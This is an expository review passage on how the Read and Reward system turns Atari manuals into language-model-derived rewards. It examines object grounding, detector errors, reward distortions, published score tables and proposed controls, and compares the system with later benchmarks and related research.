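Some of the missing answers were harmless. Skiing and Breakout have no obvious enemies, so an empty answer to the question about enemies was correct. For Tennis, RoBERTa found no objective in the official manual, but its answer about scoring gave the rule that the first player to win at least six games, with a lead of two, wins the set. Macaw still received this rule because the system joins all the answers into one context. RoBERTa found no answer about scoring in the official Ms. Pac-Man manual, which was a more serious gap.

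The official manuals also supplied more advice. When the system asked how to succeed in Skiing, the answer was to learn to control the tips of the skis and avoid trouble. That is sensible, but it doesn't identify an event that the program could reward. The answer about enemies in Ms. Pac-Man starts correctly with "Ghosts" but continues into the advice about energy pills, which has little to do with the question.

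Wikipedia's short descriptions avoided most of this clutter. Macaw's verdicts from the two sources agreed well, and the agents reached the same scores with either one. A short text can match a long one because the reward depends only on whether each verdict is Yes or No, so extra detail makes no difference unless it changes a verdict. The comparison gives some evidence that the system can handle different writing styles. It is a weak test of whether a longer manual contains more useful information, since the system would have discarded most of that information anyway.

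### What a current model would fix

Several of these losses came from the two small models that Wu and colleagues used, RoBERTa from 2019 and Macaw from 2021. A current language model can read a three-page manual in one pass, so it does not have to split the text into chunks or join answers that do not belong together. It can write a summary in its own words, connect remarks from different pages, and recognise that "tree" and "obstacle" may refer to the same danger. It can also list the objects that matter without counting words.

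Some later systems still shorten manuals by choice. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which language models play 23 Atari games from written descriptions of the screen. Its manuals came from websites such as AtariAge, which Wu and colleagues also used. A large language model summarised each manual in at most 300 tokens, covering the controls, the scoring and how the game ends. The playing model received this summary in its instructions, but the summary was not used to produce rewards. Such a summary can preserve a conditional rule, but only if the summarising model treats the rule as important enough to keep.

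A better model would not fix the judging question. If the system asked one of today's models whether to hit a ghost and accepted only Yes or No, it would still lose the exception for the energy pill, which the model might have included in a longer answer. The single verb "hit", the lack of a neutral answer and the flat reward of 5 would also remain.

The Pac-Man instructions in *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing models, include "Avoid ghosts, or eat them after grabbing a power pellet", so the reward for touching a ghost should depend on whether the player has grabbed a power pellet. A system in the style of Read and Reward could easily be changed to ask when touching an object is good and store a separate verdict for each condition. It could also have the model write the reward as code, as *OCALM* (2024) does, since code can express conditions. The *GameWorld* instructions also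 list tips separately from the objective, which makes it easier to keep advice out of the reward.

### How well current models handle complicated rules

Longer rulebooks contain many exceptions of this sort, and even recent models often misapply them. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 240 problems that require finding rules in original documents and applying them to a situation described across several files. The subjects range from tax to game rules, and the 45 game problems involve between five and six rules on average.

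The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 55.29 per cent across all subjects and 71.99 per cent on games. When given the necessary rules in advance, it scored 69.20 per cent on games, slightly lower than when it had to find them itself. Finding the rules therefore no longer seems to be its main obstacle on games, and most of its remaining errors come from applying them. An older model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored 34.60 per cent when it had to find the rules and 60.19 per cent when given them.

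These problems are much harder than deciding whether a skier should hit a tree, so the scores do not mean that current models would misread a quarter of an Atari manual. The scores are also not an upper limit for 2026, because the experimenters did not test GPT-6 Astra, which they used to build the problems.

In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at exceptions and conflicts. One of their examples is a shop that gives refunds within seven days, refuses them for opened items, but still allows them for defective ones. The rule about ghosts also combines a general rule with a condition that reverses it. To build the test, they took simple if-then rules from real documents, added complications in five rounds, and combined five of the resulting rules in each problem. The best scores among 11 models were 53.83 out of 100 when all five rules came from one collection of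 documents and 50.27 when they came from several. The scores covered the quality of the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so a low score does not always mean a wrong answer.

### Systems that read whole rulebooks

Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to turn complete game rules into working simulations. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full rules of a game and records of five matches between random players. The model wrote a Python program that calculates the legal moves, the result of each move and the reward. The system then compared the program's predictions with the recorded matches and sent any errors back to the model to correct.

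The model wrote correct programs for all five games in which players can see everything, including two the researchers invented. It had more trouble with gin rummy, a card game whose scoring involves several steps. A player ends the round, the opponent may add cards to that player's sets, and both count their leftover cards and check for a special penalty. After 500 calls to the model, fewer than 80 per cent of the program's predictions on new test data were correct.

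Invented games matter in such tests because a language model may have learned about a famous game in training. Gemini could write a chess program without reading the rules, and a model that judges ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man may be relying on its training. *Boardwalk* (2025), which tests whether models can program 12 board games from written rules, removes the names of the games and their pieces to address this, and six of its games are obscure. Wu and colleagues' four games are all well known, so their experiments cannot fully separate what the manual contributed from what the models had already learned.

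These programs use the game's own result as the reward. In the similar programs described in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), the reward function returns each player's payoff when the game ends. A perfect copy of Skiing made this way would therefore have the same delayed reward as the original.

To reward intermediate steps, a model has to judge which positions are promising, and such judgements are harder to check than rules. Lehrach and colleagues asked Gemini to write functions that estimate the value of a position. The recorded matches contain no correct values to compare with these estimates, so the researchers generated several functions and chose the best through a tournament. Li, Schultz and colleagues' system in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly rewrites such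 functions for each game and chooses which to develop by how well they play.

Read and Reward has no comparable check. Once Macaw labels an object good or bad, the label stays fixed throughout training, even if the agent's experience contradicts it. A few recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man in which the score rises after contact with a blue ghost would show that the −5 penalty is sometimes wrong. To use that evidence, the program would also need to distinguish a blue ghost from a dangerous one on the screen.

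## How does the program know that an event in the text has happened?

To apply any rule from a manual, a program first has to find the objects the rule mentions, such as the ghosts in a rule about which ghosts are dangerous. Suppose the language model has correctly decided that hitting a tree in Skiing is bad, so w(tree) = −5. The game displays a grid of coloured pixels, and another program has to work out which pixels are the tree and which are the skier. Until it does, d(tree, t) in the reward formula is 0 at every step, and the agent never receives the penalty.

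Researchers call this problem grounding, which means linking a word to the thing it names in the agent's observations. Wu and colleagues found it a significant obstacle and tried to solve it from the screen alone in only one of their four games, Skiing. Ready-made object detectors such as Mask R-CNN already worked reasonably well for indoor navigation, but Atari objects looked too different from the detectors' training images.

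### Finding a tree on the screen

The Skiing system starts with SPACE, a neural network that learns to separate objects from background without labelled examples. It learns by rebuilding each image from separate pieces, and draws a bounding box around each piece it treats as an object. Wu and colleagues trained it on 50,000 random screens from the game. SPACE doesn't label the boxes, so the system still can't distinguish trees from flags.

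The names come from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with descriptions. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a word into another, and the two vectors point in similar directions when the word fits the image. The system compares the contents of each box with the object words that TF-IDF picked from the manual:

label(box) = the word k with the largest cos(u(box), v(k)),

where u(box) is the vector for the image in the box, v(k) is the vector for the word, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If a box scores 0.27 for "tree", 0.25 for "flag" and 0.21 for "mogul" (a bump in the snow), its label is "tree". With margins as narrow as in this invented case, a slight change in the image can change the label. Wu and colleagues did find that CLIP's labels were unreliable over time.

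The system therefore uses a tracker, a program that follows each box from frame to frame, and gives every box its most frequent label. If CLIP labels a box "tree, tree, flag, tree, mogul, tree" in successive frames, the system treats it as a tree throughout. This corrects occasional errors, but it doesn't help when CLIP mislabels an object most of the time or when SPACE never draws a box around it.

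Finally, a simple rule decides whether the skier has hit something. Wu and colleagues assume that the distance between objects is enough to identify any interaction in an Atari game. They count a hit whenever another object's box intersects the player's box. Boxes A and B intersect when

left(A) < right(B) and left(B) < right(A),
top(A) < bottom(B) and top(B) < bottom(A),

with vertical positions measured downwards from the top of the screen. Suppose the skier's box covers columns 70 to 80, the tree's box covers columns 78 to 94, and the two also overlap vertically. The system registers a hit and the agent receives −5. Because boxes are rectangular and trees are not, the overlapping corner may contain only snow, so a skier who narrowly avoids a tree can still receive the penalty.

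### Where the Skiing system failed

Wu and colleagues published two frames in which the system went wrong. In one, SPACE drew a single box around both the skier and a tree, and CLIP labelled it "tree". The skier then had no separate box that could intersect the tree's, so the penalty did not trigger properly. In the other frame, the skier was next to a flag that SPACE had not detected, and the agent missed its bonus.

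Both errors happened when the skier was close to another object, which is when the reward depends on the detector. A detector could locate every tree in the many frames where the skier is far from one and still miss most collisions, so its average accuracy over all frames may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the reward.

Detection was likely to be harder in other Atari games. Wu and colleagues consider Skiing one of the easiest because its objects are distinct and its background is white.

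### Reading positions from the game's memory

For Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the experimenters avoided the image altogether and used ground-truth object state, meaning positions read from the game's memory. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator lets other programs read them. Wu and colleagues labelled about 15 frames by hand with the names and coordinates of objects. They then fitted a linear regression from the memory to those coordinates. If the regression uses every byte, it has the form

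x(object) = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₁₂₈m₁₂₈ + b,

where m₁ to m₁₂₈ are the values of the bytes, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights a and the constant b. In the simplest case, one byte might hold the ball's horizontal position plus 48. That byte then needs a weight of 1, the others need 0, and b is −48.

The regression gives one position for each name, so it fails when a game shows several objects of the same kind. It could not be used for Skiing, which often has several trees on the screen at once. The many identical pellets in Ms. Pac-Man cause the same problem.

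Because the system detects events by reading the game's memory, the results from these three games test whether it can read a manual and judge events, but hardly test whether it can recognise them. Only Skiing tested the whole process, from manual and pixels to reward. Reading game memory is also not an option for a robot in a kitchen.

The concession matters less if training takes place in a simulator. Only the reward needs the object positions, so an agent whose policy uses the screen can play without them once training is over. Researchers still rely on this. *OVSegDT* (2025) trains an agent to navigate to objects, including kinds that were absent from its training data. At each step, part of its reward is

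0.5 × (reduction in distance to the target + increase in the target's area in the image),

with each term limited to between −1 and 1. Both terms use the true values and not a detector's estimates.

### A general tool for Atari

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of information available for many more games. Its software lists the category, position, size and colour of each object on the screen. It can do this by reading the game's memory, a method that covered 44 games at publication, or by finding objects from their colours and usual positions, which covered 46.

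To decode the memory, the researchers used the colour method to track objects while people and programs played, and looked for bytes that changed along with the objects. They also altered individual bytes to see what changed on the screen. The resulting rules are more elaborate than a single regression and can combine several values to calculate one position. The rules work for Skiing despite its many trees.

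The main measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported objects that are correct) with recall R (the share of actual objects that the program reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On seven games, the memory method averaged 93.9 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for SPACE and 77.3 per cent for SPOC, a later detector. The seven did not include Skiing, but they did include two of Wu and colleagues' other games, Ms. Pac-Man and Tennis. SPACE scored 0.4 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man and 3.6 per cent on Tennis, so the Skiing system would probably have failed on both.

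For Skiing, the memory method scored 96.2 per cent with a random player and 94.2 per cent with a trained one. These scores measure its agreement, to within five pixels, with the researchers' own colour method. When the two methods disagree, the memory method is sometimes right. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, it can locate a ghost that has blinked out of view.

The object lists leave out fixed scenery such as maze walls, so a rule about walls would need another source of information. Otherwise the lists are convenient for defining rewards, and later systems have language models write reward programs that use them.

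### How a missed tree changes the objective

Missed events slow learning and can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose careful play in Skiing touches 8 flags and no trees, while reckless play touches 10 flags and 3 trees. With a bonus of 5 for each flag and a penalty of 5 for each tree, careful play earns 8 × 5 = 40 and reckless play earns 10 × 5 − 3 × 5 = 35. If the program misses the tree collisions, reckless play earns 50 instead.

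Suppose the detector catches only a fraction p of the tree contacts. Reckless play then earns 50 − 15p on average, which is more than 40 whenever p is below two thirds.

| Share of tree contacts detected | Careful play | Reckless play |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 35 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 40 |
| Half | 40 | 42.5 |
| None | 40 | 50 |

The manual and the language model's output are the same in every row. But when the detector misses half the tree contacts, an agent that maximises this reward learns to ski recklessly. Losing time in a crash might discourage recklessness, but in Skiing the time penalty comes through the environment reward, which is weak or late.

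The balance between different errors matters more than their total. If the detector catches a share q of flag contacts, careful play earns 40q and reckless play earns 50q − 15p. Reckless play comes out ahead when

p < ⅔ × q.

If the detector misses half of all events, careful play still earns more reward than reckless play, 20 to 17.5. If it instead catches every flag but only half the trees, it makes fewer mistakes, but reckless play earns more.

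False alarms can distort the objective too. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a flag contact in 1 per cent of steps. A fast run of 500 steps collects about 5 false bonuses, worth 25 points. A slow run of 4,500 steps collects about 45, worth 225 points, which is far more than all the real flags are worth. Unless discounting or the game's own reward outweighs this, the agent learns to prolong its runs.

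When an event is rare, many of the signals from even an accurate detector are false alarms. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office laid out as a grid of 108 squares, two of which contain coffee machines. A sensor detects a coffee machine 99 per cent of the time when there is one, and gives no signal 99 per cent of the time when there isn't. If an agent makes 10,800 visits spread evenly over the squares, 200 of them are to a coffee machine, and the sensor fires on 198 of those. It also fires on 106 of the other 10,600 visits. The chance that a signal is correct is therefore 198 / (198 + 106), or about 65 per cent.

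Most methods for learning reward rules from detected events assume a perfect detector, Parac and colleagues point out. Theirs works with the probability that each event occurred. In their experiments it did about as well as agents that received handwritten reward rules. The same idea could soften the penalties from a manual:

expected payment = w(e) × P(event e happened, given the detector's output).

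The agent would then lose 3.25 points instead of 5 for a tree signal with a 65 per cent chance of being correct. The sensor in the coffee example has fixed error rates, however. If a detector fails mainly when the skier and the tree are touching, a probability based on its overall accuracy will be wrong in the frames that matter most.

### Events that are not contacts

Even a perfect detector would not be enough, because many events that a manual describes are not contacts. A skier may pass through a gate without touching either flag's box. A skier who passes just outside the gate can touch a box and earn the bonus, even though the game counts the gate as missed.

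A better rule would pair the flags and check, when the skier draws level with them, whether

x(left flag) < x(skier) < x(right flag).

The program can detect "pass through the gate" using only the coordinates the system already has, but someone has to turn the phrase into a test on those coordinates.

Missing a gate is harder to detect because no objects touch. The program has to identify the gate and register that the skier has gone past without crossing the line between its flags. If the program never finds the flags, it can't penalise a miss, and if it loses track of the skier for a moment, it may penalise a clean pass.

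Wu and colleagues acknowledge two other cases where their rule would fail. One is a three-dimensional game such as Minecraft, where boxes in an image can overlap because one object is in front of another. A player looking past a nearby fence at a distant tree would seem to be touching both. The other is a setting where the same objects can interact in several ways. A robot's hand touches a mug whether it lifts, fills or knocks over the mug. For these cases, they suggest using research on video understanding to track more kinds of events.

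### Word-guided detectors in robotics

Grounding has become much easier for everyday physical objects. An open-vocabulary detector takes a word or phrase and draws boxes around matching objects. A segmentation model can then produce a mask for each object, which marks its exact pixels. Together they serve the same purpose as SPACE and CLIP, usually without training on the particular scene.

In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024) used such models to reward Spot robots, which have four legs and an arm. The tasks included moving a chair and sweeping a paper bag into a target area. A detector found the named object, a segmentation model outlined it, and depth measurements gave its position in three dimensions. The reward depended on that position, for example how far the chair was from its goal. After roughly 8 to 15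 hours of practice per training run, the robots succeeded in about 80 per cent of trials on average.

The researchers still had to adjust the grounding for each task. The paper bag kept changing shape, and the detector labelled it as different kinds of object, so they searched for "bag" and seven other labels, including "envelope" and "street sign". They set the minimum confidence for a detection at 0.1 for the bag and 0.4 for the chair. They also had to discard detections outside the robots' pen, because the detector found chairs beyond the railings.

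*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) rewards a robot for finding an object and keeping it in view of its wrist camera. When the detector finds several candidates, a colour filter chooses between them. Wording can matter less when the objects are simple. In *SegDAC* (2025), where the detector looks for things such as "robot" and "cube", replacing the words with synonyms made no measurable difference. But SegDAC uses the detected objects as input to the policy, so a detection error does not change the reward.

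A detector that supplies the reward faces a harder test, as Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot arm has a camera near its hand, so an object looks larger as the arm approaches it. The reward is based on the size of the target's mask:

R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10f)) − 1,

where f is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. A mask that covers 5 per cent of the image gives 0.24, and one that covers 20 per cent gives 0.76.

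A real robot arm learned to reach the objects on a table within 60,000 steps using a detector called Detic, but failed with another detector, Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO often detected the target where there was none, and the agent pursued the rewards from these false detections instead of reaching for the object.

Yet Grounding DINO worked well on a different arm whose policy had already learned in simulation with correct masks. The detector only had to show the finished policy where the target was, and the arm succeeded in 96 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 92 per cent with unfamiliar ones. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the result is consistent with a detector's errors doing more harm during training, when an agent earns more reward by seeking them out, than afterwards, when the policy runs into them only by chance.

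### Vision-language models on game screens

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can describe a game screen without a separate detector. Some systems have a model score how well the whole image matches a text, which avoids the need to list objects.

In *Where It Breaks* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to convert Pac-Man screens into maps. With its visual part trained on mazes of one size, the model got 48.2 per cent of 531 maps exactly right. Training on several sizes raised this to 75.5 per cent, and further training of the language part raised it to 80.4 per cent. A map counts as wrong if even one cell is wrong, so on the largest mazes, which have 525 cells, a model could read more than 99.9 per cent of cells correctly and still get one map in five wrong.

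A single misread position can leave a lasting error in the program's map. In one case, the model placed Pac-Man one cell away from the true position, inside a wall. The program that maintained the map treated any cell Pac-Man occupied as open floor, so it replaced the wall with floor. The next reading of Pac-Man's position was correct, but the map kept the error. A reward that depended on this map could repeat the error long after the model had read the screen correctly.

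Correct positions were not always enough either. Wang and colleagues examined 431 moments from four games in which the program had the right positions for Pac-Man and the pellets but often lacked the ghosts' headings. In 292 of those moments, its safety check rejected every move it tested. That number fell to 92 when they supplied the true headings for the ghosts they could match. An event such as "a ghost is chasing you" also depends on movement, which a list of positions from one frame does not contain.

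In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's difficulty in reading images holds back its learning. They trained models on two visual puzzles and two games, either with the image alone or with the image and a caption describing it. Captions improved learning in all four. The difference was largest in a longest-path puzzle, where the model made little progress from images alone but soon reached nearly the best possible score with captions. A caption helps in much the same way as reading positions from memory, since the model no longer has to extract everything from the pixels.

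### Have better detectors removed the problem?

Wu and colleagues expected that progress in vision-language models would give their system reliable grounding "in the foreseeable future". That has largely happened for common objects in camera images, such as chairs and fruit, although researchers still tune prompts and filter out false detections. On game screens, the best results here come from training a model on the particular game or reading the game's memory. None of these later projects repeated the Skiing experiment with a modern detector, so they don't show how many of the collisions missed in that experiment a modern detector would catch. A better detector would still need a rule for events such as missing a gate.

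They also argue that the system doesn't have to detect everything, noting that it improved play in Ms. Pac-Man without locating the energy pills. But whether an omission is harmless depends on what is missing. In the Skiing example, a system that found every flag but no trees would give reckless play 50 points and careful play 40.

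## How much does reading the manual help?

Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout give the clearest measure of what the manual added, because Wu and colleagues read object positions in those games directly from the games' memory. The manual helped a lot in Tennis and had mixed results in Ms. Pac-Man. The published figures for Breakout contradict each other. Final scores improved only when the experimenters held back the game's own score until the end.

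### Scores under delayed reward

The emulated games normally reward the agent as it earns points. Wu and colleagues delayed the reward, so the agent received its final score all at once when the game ended. They argue that many real tasks work this way, as when a robot finds out only at the end whether it has poured the coffee. They also state that the delay does not change the optimisation problem, which is true if the agent maximises its total score but not if it maximises a discounted return.

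They added the text-derived reward to several learning algorithms. The main one, A2C (advantage actor-critic), learns a policy together with V(s), an estimate of the return from state s. It judges each action by its advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the return after taking action a in state s. If the agent expected a return of 1 and an action leads to a return of 3, the advantage is 2, and A2C makes that action more likely. A bonus for touching the ball in Tennis raises the return of the actions just before the contact, so the agent can learn from them long before the match ends.

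The experimenters also tried PPO, a related algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once, and R2D1, whose network retains information from earlier frames. The scores below are averages over three training runs, with the spread between runs after the ±.

| Game | Algorithm | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | A2C | −23 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 2.2 |
| Tennis | PPO | −23 ± 1.0 | −8.1 ± 2.3 |
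| Tennis | R2D1 | −23.0 ± 1.3 | −2.2 ± 3.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | A2C | 387.1 ± 66.2 | 455.2 ± 63.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | 200.1 ± 65.4 | −284.2 ± 67.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R2D1 | 1,999.2 ± 109.2 | 3,001.3 ± 203.2 |
| Breakout | A2C | 2.1 ± 0.3 | −4.5 ± 3.0 |
| Breakout | PPO | 1.9 ± 0.5 | −10.2 ± 0.1 |
| Breakout | R2D1 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 10 ± 3.0 |

All three algorithms did much better at Tennis with the manual. They still lost, but the matches were far closer than without it, when they lost almost every point. R2D1 also improved clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. A2C gained 68 points there, but that is about the size of the spread between runs, and with only three runs it could easily be chance.

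The table lists scores of −4.5, −10.2 and −284.2 for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, which are impossible because the score in both games starts at zero and can only rise. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the agents with the manual as consistently better. That description would fit if the minus signs were misprints, because 4.5, 10.2 and 284.2 are all higher than the matching scores without the manual. The figures might instead include penalties from the text-derived reward. Neither explanation accounts for another table in the same paper, in which A2C with the manual scores 14 on Breakout.

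Part of the manual's advantage may also come from reward clipping, which could have made the task unusually hard for agents without the manual. Wu and colleagues note that most implementations clip rewards, cutting large values down to a fixed limit, so any reward between 2 and 50 should work as well as 5. If a program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, it also clips the delayed score. Final scores of 200 and 3,000 in Ms. Pac-Man would both reach the agent as 1, so it could not distinguish a good game from a poor one.

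Wu and colleagues also cite as evidence a strong positive correlation between the text-derived reward and the game score during A2C's training. This fits their view that the agent benefits from pursuing the bonuses, but two quantities that both rise as an agent improves will be correlated even if one does not cause the other.

### Normal scoring and the 112-fold speed-up

When the agent received points as it earned them, the manual did not improve its final score, but Wu and colleagues report that the manual made training faster. They measured how many steps Agent57 needed with the manual to match the score it reached without the manual after one million steps.

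| Game | Steps needed with the manual | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 600,000 | 1.67 times |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 510,000 | 2 times |
| Breakout | 8,911 | 112 times |

The paper's text presents these figures as results under normal scoring, but the table's caption places them under delayed reward. If the text is right, a manual can save training time even in a game that already rewards the agent often. If the caption is right, the paper gives no figures to support its claim of faster training under normal scoring.

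The Breakout speed-up is hard to interpret under either schedule. It depends on how much the agent without the manual had learned by the millionth step. If that agent was still playing almost at random, an agent with the manual could match it after a few lucky games, and the speed-up would be huge even if neither played well. A million steps is also very early in training for Agent57. At the usual four frames per step, that is 4 million frames, compared with 78 billion in Agent57's full training.

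### Skiing and the press reports

On Skiing, where the system worked from the screen image, A2C with the manual scored 60 per cent better than random play. It also beat both A2C without the manual and MuZero, a stronger algorithm that plans with a learned model of the game. Wu and colleagues report a remaining gap of 50 per cent to Agent57.

Random play scores about −17,098, so removing 60 per cent of that leaves about −6,800. Agent57 finished close to the human benchmark of −4,337, and 50 per cent worse than that is about −6,500. The two percentages give roughly the same result, a run of 65 to 68 seconds including penalties, compared with about 43 seconds for the human benchmark. The difference is equivalent to missing four or five more gates.

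Reports of how much training this took vary widely. The preprint's abstract gives 1,000 times fewer frames than Agent57, but its results section gives "more than 10 times fewer". The abstract of the conference version by Wu and colleagues omits the thousandfold figure. The Decoder's *AI speedruns by reading the game manual* traces a larger figure, 6,000, to an interview that the first author, Yue Wu, gave to *New Scientist*. The same article puts the agent's training at 13 million frames, and 78 billion divided by 13 million is 6,000.

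All three ratios compare the training needed to reach different scores. The agent with the manual stopped well short of Agent57's score, so the ratios don't show that it would reach that score with less training. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* had already shown large savings over Agent57 without any text, with a much better score than the agent with the manual. The comparison with plain A2C is more informative because the learning algorithm is the same.

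### What the comparison isolates

Even that comparison changes several things at once. The agent with the manual receives rewards during the game, while the other agent receives them only at the end. The rewards during the game also depend on object positions, and the manual supplies only the sign of each reward.

In Tennis and Breakout, the manual therefore contributes very little. The only useful information is a Yes to the question of whether the player should hit the ball. A random guess would be right half the time, and a programmer who had never read the manual would probably choose the same bonus.

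Wu and colleagues did not report a test with a scrambled or false manual. In Civilization II, a scrambled manual accounted for about half of the real manual's apparent benefit, so such a control can change the interpretation considerably. For Read and Reward, several simple controls would separate the possible causes:

- **A bonus for every contact.** If this works as well as the manual, frequent rewards and object positions explain the gain.
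- **Random signs.** The experimenters would keep the same objects and the same size of reward, but choose each sign by chance.
- **A false manual.** The text would have the same length and vocabulary but reverse the rules, for example by stating that hitting trees saves time.
- **No manual at all.** Macaw would answer the same questions without any extracted text.

The last control addresses prior knowledge, since Macaw may already associate ghosts with danger and tennis players with hitting balls. If it gives the same answers without the manual, the agent receives the same rewards and reading has contributed nothing. The matching scores from the official manuals and Wikipedia do not rule this out, because the scores would also match if Macaw's answers depended on neither text.

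Current language models make it harder to measure how much the manual helps, because they have probably learned from many guides to these games. A model may correctly identify Ms. Pac-Man's power pellets even if the manual omits them. This prior knowledge is useful to someone who only wants a good reward, but it doesn't show how well the system would perform with a new machine whose manual is the only source of information.

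### A test with altered rules

One way to tell whether a model is using the manual or what it remembers about the game is to change the game so that what it remembers is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that can do this, HackAtari, which offers more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. HackAtari cannot edit the games' source code, so it overwrites values in memory while a game is running.

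One variation of Pong can expose a false impression of skill. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height by watching the paddle. The variation freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is no harder to return, but agents that had relied on the paddle now miss it.

Delfosse and colleagues tested trained agents on variations of 17 games, most of which made the game easier. Every type of agent scored lower on average on the variations than on the original games. The researchers also gave 128 people 10 to 15 minutes of practice on one of 15 games, followed by 15 minutes on the original and 15 on a variation. People adapted far better than the agents. The agents had no manuals or text-derived rewards, so the experiment tests how well a trained policy performs when the game changes.

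To test whether reading the manual helps, researchers could train new agents on the original game and on a version with an altered rule, pairing each version with both the original manual and one rewritten to match the altered rule. The alteration should make a good event bad or a bad event good. Many HackAtari variations only remove a danger, such as the Kangaroo variation that switches off the monkeys and coconuts. The correct reward for touching them would then be zero, which Read and Reward cannot assign. A version of Ms. Pac-Man whose ghosts are always edible would be a better choice.

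| Manual given to the model | Reward for touching a ghost if the model follows the text | Reward if the model relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original: ghosts are dangerous | −5 | −5 |
| Altered: ghosts are always good to eat | +5 | −5 |

Experimenters could check these verdicts with a few questions before training any agent. To measure the effect on play, let S(game, manual) be the agent's score, on a scale that makes the two games comparable. With O for original and A for altered, the benefit of reading is

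½ × [S(O, O) − S(O, A)] + ½ × [S(A, A) − S(A, O)].

Each bracket compares two agents in the same game, with the same object positions and the same size of reward. Suppose the agent with the matching manual scores 60 in the original game and the agent with the wrong manual scores 40, while in the altered game they score 70 and 30. The benefit is ½ × (60 − 40) + ½ × (70 − 30) = 30. If the model relies on memory, its verdicts are the same for both manuals and the benefit is about zero.

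No published experiment of this kind seems to have used a reward derived from text. The closest ones used Read to Fight Monsters and Messenger, but their rewards came from the game.

Changing the names is another way to limit what a model can recall. Li and colleagues' TextAtari benchmark includes an "obscured" condition that replaces words such as "ghost" and "paddle" with "item" in the description of each screen. It leaves the game summary at the start of the prompt unchanged, so a model could still recognise the game. A stricter version would also disguise the names in the summary and the manual.

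### The same kind of text as advice

TextAtari also measures how much a manual helps a model that plays the game directly. Li and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five random seeds and stopping each game after 1,000 steps to save money. The model received a summary of the manual in one condition and a sample of expert play in another. Together, the summary and the expert play raised scores by more than 100 per cent on average.

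More than 90 per cent of the model and game combinations still scored below 10 per cent of human performance. When scores are this low, even a small gain is a large percentage increase. A model that improves from 1 point to 3 has gained 200 per cent but may still be playing badly. The comparison understates what instructions contribute, though, because even the basic condition included a short description of the game and its goal. The models were also small, so their low scores do not show what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do with a manual.

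In 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Policy Learning from Tutorial Books via Understanding, Rehearsing and Introspecting*, gave text a much larger role. They used football tutorial books to train an agent for a football simulator, and the agent could not practise in the simulator during training. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the books paragraph by paragraph and writes pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for what players should do, how the game changes and which results are good. It then merges related pieces.
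2. Language models use this pseudocode to imagine play. They choose an action, predict the next state and assign a reward, and then repeat the process from the new state.
3. A learning algorithm trains a small policy network on the imagined play.

The imagined rewards and states can be wrong, and an agent could learn to exploit the errors. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each reward:

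r′ = r − η₁u₁ − η₂u₂.

Here r is the imagined reward, u₁ is the uncertainty about that reward, u₂ is the uncertainty about the next state, and η₁ and η₂ are the penalty weights. If r is 1, the uncertainties are 0.4 and 0.2, and both weights are 1, the agent learns from a reward of 0.4. Read and Reward has no similar penalty for uncertainty.

The resulting policy won 37 per cent of its matches against the simulator's built-in opponents, compared with 6 per cent for agents that used GPT to choose each action. Books can therefore help produce a working policy with almost no real play, although the system also had a description of the simulator and a small set of real starting positions. It is less clear how much the books contributed, because GPT already knew a great deal about football and the system differed from the GPT agents both in how it used the text and in having a separately trained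 policy.

### Tutorials and stronger models

A text may help models less as they learn more before reading it. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave step-by-step tutorials to agents that operate desktop software. The agents attempted 360 tasks with up to 15 steps each.

| Model | Success without tutorial | Success with tutorial | Gain in percentage points |
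|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 40.6% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.5% | 47.8% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.4% | 60.7% | 3.3 |

The gain was smaller for the stronger models, partly because they had fewer failures to correct. But it also fell as a share of failures, from about 16 per cent for the weakest model to 9 per cent for the middle one and 8 per cent for the strongest. The stronger models may already have known more of the procedures in the tutorials.

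Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote 250 of the 360 tutorials after searching the web. People selected and checked the other 110. Some of the benefit may therefore come from knowledge transferred from one model to another rather than from understanding a manual written for people. The tutorials also explain how to do a particular task, whereas an Atari manual mostly covers aims and rules.

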